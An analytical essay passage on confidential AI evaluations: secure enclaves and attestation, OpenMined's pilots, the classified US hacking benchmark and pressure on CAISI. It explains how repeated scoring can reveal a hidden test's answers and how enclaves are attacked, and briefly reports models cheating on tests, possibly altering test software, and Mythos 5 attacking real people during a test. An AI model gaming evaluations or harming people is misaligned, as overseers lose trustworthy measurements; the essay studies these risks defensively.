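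NIST protects the data and models it receives as controlled unclassified information, a category for government information that is not secret but officials may not share freely. That may be enough for a hospital or a small developer, but a company with a frontier model would probably want stronger protection before sending its weights to anyone. NIST's overview and FAQs do not specify whether the company would have to send its weights or whether NIST could query the model on the company's own computers, which would again expose the data to the company. The example model was open source, so NIST did not have to solve this problem at launch.

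The arrangement has a precedent in NIST's tests of face recognition software, which go back more than two decades. Developers keep their source code and send NIST compiled programs, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. NIST runs the programs on its own machines, using photographs that it does not release, such as visa photographs and police mugshots, and publishes each program's error rates.

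Face recognition is an easier case, though, because the programs can run on an ordinary server and do little except compare faces. A frontier model needs many specialised chips, its weights would be far more valuable to a thief, and its most important tests often involve tools and networks.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. It lets the evaluator and the developer use the same machine without trusting its owner with their secrets.

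The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each processor. The processor uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys that key when the enclave stops. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), and Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with an enclave mode. The ordinary processor that controls the GPU handles unencrypted text and weights, so it needs an enclave too.

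Isolation is not enough, because a program inside the enclave could copy the secrets and send them out. Both sides therefore need proof of which code is running, which the enclave provides through a process called attestation. As each layer of software loads, the enclave calculates a hash of that layer, which changes if the software does. The chip signs the hashes with its private key. The evaluator and the developer each check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hashes match software they have approved. They also give the enclave a fresh random number to include in the proof, so that nobody can reuse an old one. Ideally, the software is open and anyone who compiles it gets an identical copy, so that outsiders can match a hash to code they have read.

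Neither side sends anything secret until these checks are done. The developer then sends the weights and the evaluator sends the tasks, each over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Both must also approve the code that will use the weights and tasks. Because that code may contain trade secrets, either side can black out parts of it. A checking program then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. These functions, such as basic arithmetic on the model's numbers, cannot send data anywhere.

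The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The result could be a single score, or it could be the model's full answers, encrypted so that only the evaluator can read them. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides still have to trust the cloud company and the chip maker not to work together to defeat the protection.

### OpenMined's pilots

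OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, free software that coordinates these steps. In 2024 it tested the steps with staff from AISI and Anthropic, using public stand-ins for a secret model and a secret test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, released in 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the test was five rows of a biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that.

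CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on 27 March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, but it reports no tests.

In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot with Google DeepMind, the first with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a second test with its own unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation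 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Google has not published the number of parameters in Flash Lite, the smallest model in its family. The AVERI test ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. If that memory held all the weights at once, the model has fewer than 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, or fewer than 80 billion at one byte each. Trask and colleagues say frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, so "frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash Lite. They report no scores, so their paper is evidence that the procedure works on a small model but not that the model is safe.

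The protection was also weaker than the announcement suggests, because AVERI had to trust Google for part of what the enclave was supposed to prove. Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google could not see the test prompts, but Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified the enclave's proof. Some of the code that ran Gemini was also secret, and the engineers had not managed to limit it to an agreed list of functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Nothing suggests that Google read the prompts.

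Using another company's cloud would remove some of that dependence. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system whose sources of trust can be verified separately. Its developers tried the system on a model with 8 billion parameters.

Evaluators also need to know that the model they are testing is the one the developer sells. Because the weights are secret, the developer could supply a more cautious version. To address this, it could publish a hash of the weights and run its public service in enclaves that report the same hash, but that would be a much larger project than a single test.

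### Larger models and agents

The encryption itself slows a test very little. Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% on the H100. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, measured minimal slowdown on its newer B300 chips for an open model with 397 billion parameters.

The size of frontier models causes other problems. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 13 H100s to hold its weights, even at one byte per parameter. Engineers would have to encrypt the links between the chips and keep the timing of messages from revealing the model's design. Some developers also use chips without an enclave mode. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reported that Google's AI chips did not yet support one, and that Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and NVIDIA. A developer might have to adapt its model to different chips just for the test.

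Staff time is probably a bigger obstacle than computing. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck, and Charnock and colleagues note that all parties must be online at the same time. An evaluator with only a week before release could spend much of that week preparing.

Agent tests are harder still because an agent in a hacking test installs tools and attacks other machines, while an enclave protects its secrets partly by restricting outgoing messages. With open internet access, the agent could leak the tasks. The evaluator could also put the simulated network inside enclaves, but for a network like The Last Ones, that would mean protecting about 20 more machines and asking the developer to approve a lot more software.

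The evaluator would also need the transcripts to check for cheating, but a developer might agree to release the score and not the model's reasoning. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help catch one kind of cheating, because the machine would halt if a model altered the test software. But the enclave they describe calculates its hashes as the software loads, so it would need further checks to detect a change made during the test.

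### How repeated scoring reveals a test

Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, and a developer that gets enough results can work out the test's answers. Suppose a hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. A developer submits a program that answers "yes" to everything, and it scores 54. The developer then changes only the first answer to "no". If the score rises to 55, the correct answer is "no", and if it falls to 53, the correct answer is "yes". Doing the same for each of the next 98 questions reveals their answers, and the last answer follows from the original score, so the developer can learn every answer in 100 submissions without seeing the questions.

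Shuffling the questions makes this harder, but a program could recognise each question by its content. Rounding the scores to the nearest five points would usually hide the effect of changing one answer, but the developer could still submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse the answers in every set that scores below 50, and take a majority vote on each question. On average, the majority answer is right for about 79% of the questions.

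Picking the best of many versions, as some companies did on Chatbot Arena, is a milder form of this. Larger tests reveal their answers more slowly. On a yes-or-no test with 10,000 questions, the size of NIST's genome test, a vote among the same 100 random submissions would be right only about 53% of the time. But NIST publishes the genome score to four decimal places (0.5606 for the example model). If correct and incorrect variants are equally common in the data and the score is a plain average, four decimal places are enough to show a change in a single answer.

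The simplest defence is to limit how often a developer can submit, as NIST does in its face recognition tests. An evaluator can also use different questions for the final score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a competition that scored entries on one set of 120 puzzles while it was running and ranked them at the end on another 120, which had never been sent to a commercial service.

### Faults in the hardware

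Enclaves have failed before. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues cite attacks that read data leaking inside the processor, disturbed the chip to cause errors, or inferred secrets from side effects of its operation. Chip makers have learned from these attacks, but they still keep the lowest layers of their software secret, so evaluators and developers have to trust Intel or AMD for those layers. An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave, and the evaluator might send its tasks to that computer.

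Physical access to the machine makes some attacks easier, so it matters who keeps it. A developer may insist on keeping the machine because leaked weights can never be taken back, whereas an evaluator can eventually replace leaked tasks. The evaluator's tasks would then be on hardware owned by the company it wants to hide them from. Even so, the tasks would be better protected than they usually are now with closed models, when evaluators send the developer their prompts in plain text.

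## The classified American benchmark

AISI and CAISI keep many of their tasks secret but publish some of the scores. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a test of hacking ability whose tasks, scores and passing level could all stay secret. The order, Executive Order 14409, is public (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

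### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design the scheme. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's secret networks, while CISA helps protect civilian ones.

The three agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording leaves it unclear whether that means setting the threshold, deciding which models reach it, or both. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, the director makes the final decision on each model. NIST, which houses CAISI, advises on the scheme's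 design, but the director does not have to consult it about a determination.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, and they receive the model early so that they can use it to protect important infrastructure.

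The longest test in the American order lasts 30 calendar days, or 20 to 22 weekdays. That is about the minimum that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the officials. Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. It provides no appeal for a developer who thinks the NSA has misjudged a model.

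The order covers less than AISI's testing because the classified process measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would fall below the threshold.

### The framework and the lawsuit

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to those three companies and others, including Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the same day, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

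People briefed on the meetings told the news site Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Limiting the framework to closed models excludes Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4, which officials can test without permission after release. It also excludes American open-weight models, for which early review would be especially useful because developers cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

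Developers who were not at the meeting had little information about the voluntary review. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that these developers would stay out of the review for that reason. Keeping the rules secret may therefore reduce the number of models that officials get to test.

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework, the names of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the scheme under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. On 1 September it sued four government bodies (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It argued in its complaint that the records would lose much of their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. Protect Democracy (2026) also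 pointed out that Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that a related programme, GOLD EAGLE, depended on.

The government first released 132 pages in mid-September, almost all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. The government then reached an agreement with Protect Democracy, but in October it declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

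In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found (60 pages). But it had to list them, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list.

| Record | Length | Date | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
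| Draft executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

Officials made at least some early decisions without the final rules, although the government had not announced this. They were already clearing partners for a covered model on 25 June, more than a month before they finished the framework.

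The grounds for withholding the framework are also hard to reconcile with the August account. The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act applies only to properly classified information. If the framework was unclassified in August, either officials classified some of it later or the August description was incomplete. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by 6 November.

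A month later the review appeared to have more force than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He named neither the models nor his sources, and he did not explain how officials can reject a model under a voluntary scheme. Companies may comply because they expect refusing to do them more harm than complying.

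### Hiding a test from developers, adversaries and the public

A government can hide a test from the developer, from hostile states and criminals, or from the public. Each kind of secrecy needs its own justification, but they are hard to separate in practice because developers and adversaries can read anything the public can. Secrecy towards the public is therefore easiest to defend when a developer or an adversary could exploit the information.

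| What officials might withhold | Does hiding it make scores more valid? | Does hiding it protect security? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | Yes | Yes, if they draw on secret methods or unpatched flaws |
| The exact threshold | Slightly | Slightly |
| A model's result | No | Sometimes, for a limited time |
| The names of trusted partners | No | Possibly |
| Procedures, deadlines and legal basis | No | No |

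For a test to be valid, the model should not have seen it before, which is a reason to hide the tasks and answers from the developer. Classification alone does not hide them, because the NSA would still reveal its prompts to the company if it tested a closed model through the developer's ordinary service. The order requires protections for the developer's secrets but does not specify how officials should protect their own.

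Keeping the test valid is a weaker reason for hiding the threshold. Suppose a model counts as covered if it scores 50% or more, and a developer's new model has a true score of 52%. If each test has a standard error of 5 points, the model has a 34% chance of scoring below the threshold on one test. If the developer submits five equally capable versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores below the threshold is 88%.

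Hiding the number 50 would not prevent this, because the framework lets the developer ask whether each version is covered. Officials would do better to limit how many versions a developer can submit, and they could publish that limit without weakening the test.

Security is another reason to hide much the same tasks. A realistic hacking test might contain flaws that nobody has patched, or reveal which attacks American officials think they could not stop. Security concerns may also justify withholding a result for a time. If an unreleased model can break a widely used program, attackers would learn from an announcement where to look before engineers had fixed the program.

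The government keeps the trusted partners' names secret partly for commercial reasons. It says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Attackers might also target a company they knew had an unusually capable model. But Anthropic published the names of its main partners when it announced Mythos Preview, so at least some organisations accept that risk.

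Neither validity nor security is a good reason to hide the deadlines, the legal basis or the procedure for disputing a result. Knowing a deadline would not help a developer train a model to do better on the test, and a foreign spy gains little from learning which law an official relied on. Officials could black out any sensitive details in the seven-page framework and publish the rest, but they concluded that they could not separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

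Keeping the results secret also removes most of the value the test could have for the public. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can break into well-defended networks unaided. Suppose also that the NSA's process flags 80% of models that can do this and 10% of those that cannot. The reader's estimate should fall to about 5% if officials announce that the model is not covered, and rise to about 67% if they announce that it is. Without an announcement, the estimate stays near 20%.

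Readers could not learn much from the model's release either, because a covered model can still go on sale after its review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". His comment confirms that a review took place but not what officials found.

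### The case for classification

Government testers have an advantage over private ones if they can use what spies and military hackers know. A task based on a real foreign operation, or on a flaw known only to the NSA, is a better guide to the threat than a puzzle from a hacking competition. Such a task can exist only in a classified test, and it is unlikely to have entered a model's training data, although a similar public flaw may have.

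The NSA also has unusual expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff both to attack the leading models in tests and to handle an unexpected crisis in encryption. CAISI, with its small budget, cannot easily match that expertise. Many AI companies would probably share more about an unreleased model with an agency that is used to keeping secrets.

Events in late 2026 are a good example of useful secrecy. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing much faster than expected in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. The discussions stayed private for months, until the NSA publicly urged organisations in December to change their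 encryption and told them how.

Publishing the methods in the summer could have helped attackers. Still, the episode supports secrecy with an end date, because the government eventually told the public what it needed to do and withheld the technical details. It does not support withholding the rules officials use to decide such cases.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, as they have long done with technologies that have both civilian and military uses. She proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the testing methods classified, citing export control as a precedent. For decades, American rules set the encryption key length, in bits, above which a company needed permission to export a product, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret.

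The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a company knows the length of a key from its own design but has to measure a model's hacking ability. The result depends on the tasks, tools and token budget. A developer told that the threshold was "50% on the classified test" would learn almost nothing. Officials could instead describe the threshold in words, for example as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help. They could also use a rough public screen, such as the computing power used in training, to tell developers which models to submit. De Mooy suggests such a screen, based on either computing power or capability.

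### One agency sets and applies the standard

The NSA helps design the test, the NSA's director makes the determination, and no outsider can inspect the tasks. Outside inspection matters because even competent testers make mistakes. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro before finding that many of its tasks were broken, and AISI set a task that nobody could solve.

A fault in the benchmark matters more when a score triggers a decision. Suppose the threshold is 50% and a fifth of the tasks are impossible. A model that can solve 60% of the sound tasks will score 48% and avoid the designation. If the scoring program instead passes every attempt at the impossible tasks, a model that can solve only 45% of the sound tasks will score 56%, and its developer may face an unwarranted delay. Neither error would be visible to the public, because no record would be published.

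Developers could catch some of these mistakes if officials showed them the results. But a company would need transcripts to notice, for example, that its model had failed because a tool was badly configured, or had passed a task without using the intended skill. The order provides only for sharing assessments when officials consider it appropriate. A developer also has little reason to report an error in its favour.

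Congress could pay independent assessors to do this checking. They would need security clearances and could not take funding from the developers or the NSA. The United States already funds non-profit research centres, including some run by RAND and MITRE, that do classified work for government agencies. The assessors could inspect a random sample of tasks and publish only the proportion they found faulty. If 10% of the tasks were faulty, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

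Such assessors would still depend on the government for their clearances, which officials could use to pressure them. A fixed term and a right to report to Congress would reduce that risk. De Mooy notes that a bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require independent audits and security testing of frontier systems. But auditing companies would not by itself provide a check on the NSA.

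The NSA can also use the models it judges to find flaws, which helps it defend American networks and break into foreign ones. The order directs officials to help government agencies get access to covered models where appropriate. If a model is widely available, however, engineers may use it to find and patch a flaw that the NSA was using to get into a foreign network. This would give the agency a reason unrelated to public safety to favour delay. No public evidence shows that this has affected a decision, but such evidence would be hard to find because the decisions are secret.

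The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models that developers hand over. If officials have written those limits, they have not published them.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

About ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used other means to restrict two models. The Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to end foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy.

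The department used export controls, so the order's promise not to create a licensing system did not protect Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private.

Customers also objected. In a declaration supporting the lawsuit, filed by Protect Democracy (2026), a representative of Legion, a company that builds with these AI models, complained that models had disappeared without notice, published criteria or any process for restoring them. Legion could not tell which developers were taking part in the review or whether the next model it relied on might also disappear. Such a company might reasonably choose a less capable model, or a foreign one whose weights it could keep.

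The government's motives are harder to judge because of its history with Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The NSA is part of the Pentagon. Protect Democracy treats this history as a reason not to trust the administration with secret powers over AI companies.

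There were also good reasons to worry about the models. AISI had already shown that Mythos Preview could take over a small company network. Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test in July, but that was after the shutdown and cannot explain the decision. The June order may have been based on a sound assessment, a political grievance or both. A short public finding, like those AISI publishes without revealing its tasks, would have helped outsiders judge which it was.

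### Pressure on CAISI

Unlike the NSA, CAISI is a civilian body, and it does unclassified work and has published its methods. But in June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented the executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The same people said the White House had told CAISI to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

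CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over evaluation, and complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, which has an interest in being tested by a body it knows, lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers, but CAISI also had support in Congress. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, argued that publishing CAISI's findings helps other researchers, and praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

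The halt either did not last or did not cover everything. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after completing it. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. Both assessments appeared before or shortly after the framework's deadline, so CAISI did not wait for officials to finish implementing the order.

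Both models are Chinese, and their developers either had released the weights or had promised to. They therefore fell outside the framework, and their results revealed no American company's secrets. This makes it plausible that officials exempted Chinese models or approved the two reports individually, though none has confirmed either explanation. The GLM-5.2 assessment named American models and gave their scores, so CAISI was not under a complete ban on publishing American results in mid-July. The K3 assessment, six days later, did not name the American models.

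CAISI also seems to have narrowed what it publishes about Chinese models. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered censorship and propaganda. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study those subjects and publish evaluations as appropriate. The omission is odd if CAISI's aim was to criticise China, and it suggests that a preference for findings that flatter American companies doesn't fully explain what it publishes.

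Khanna also asked about CAISI's leaders. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. Some officials thought the dispute with Anthropic was the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, although Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House also forced him out. The head of NIST has been acting director since, and a temporary director with another full-time job is poorly placed to resist White House instructions.

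On 8 November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account comes from two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That fits the public record, as the centre appears to have published no new model assessment since the one on Kimi K3. NIST's page for CAISSI still lists the July assessment of GLM-5.2 under its news.

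The informal arrangement could help the centre, because people close to the president can get it the money and attention it needs. But informal instructions leave less of a record than formal ones, so Congress and the courts would find it harder to establish who stopped a report and why. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a score, but there is evidence of interference in who led CAISI and whether it could publish. Given that evidence, readers cannot infer anything about a model from the lack of a CAISI report on it.

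Because the White House may have approved the publication of these assessments, conclusions drawn from them as a set require more caution. Assessments that embarrassed an American company may have been withheld. The methods and numbers in the published assessments are no less reliable for this.

### What protects AISI

AISI published its study of cheating in July, its incident report in August and its investigation of Mythos 5 in October. Some of these reports embarrassed AISI, and others embarrassed companies whose cooperation it needs. AISI published them while keeping its tasks secret, which is good evidence that a government can protect sensitive tests and still publish useful results.

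It is less clear what would stop a British minister from doing what Cairncross reportedly did. AISI, like CAISI, is part of a government department, so it lacks the independence of a court or a university. It seems to be protected mostly by its position and by habit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes AISI as its government's primary office for frontier AI, whereas CAISI has had to compete with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and others for the right to judge models. AISI also has more money and a longer record of regular publication, so it would attract attention if it suddenly stopped publishing.

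AISI's inability to block a model may also help, because it gives companies and ministers less reason to fight over a particular finding. If Britain gave AISI authority over releases, a score could cost a developer months of sales, and the pressure to change or suppress it would grow. The same would be true of CAISI if Congress strengthened it.

These protections might not last if a government wanted to please the AI industry or decided that GCHQ should do all serious testing. A duty to publish a summary of every completed test within a fixed time would be harder to abandon quietly. AISI could still withhold tasks and dangerous details if it listed each omission and gave the reason. Ministers who wanted to suppress a result would then have to defend that decision, rather than simply not announce the result.
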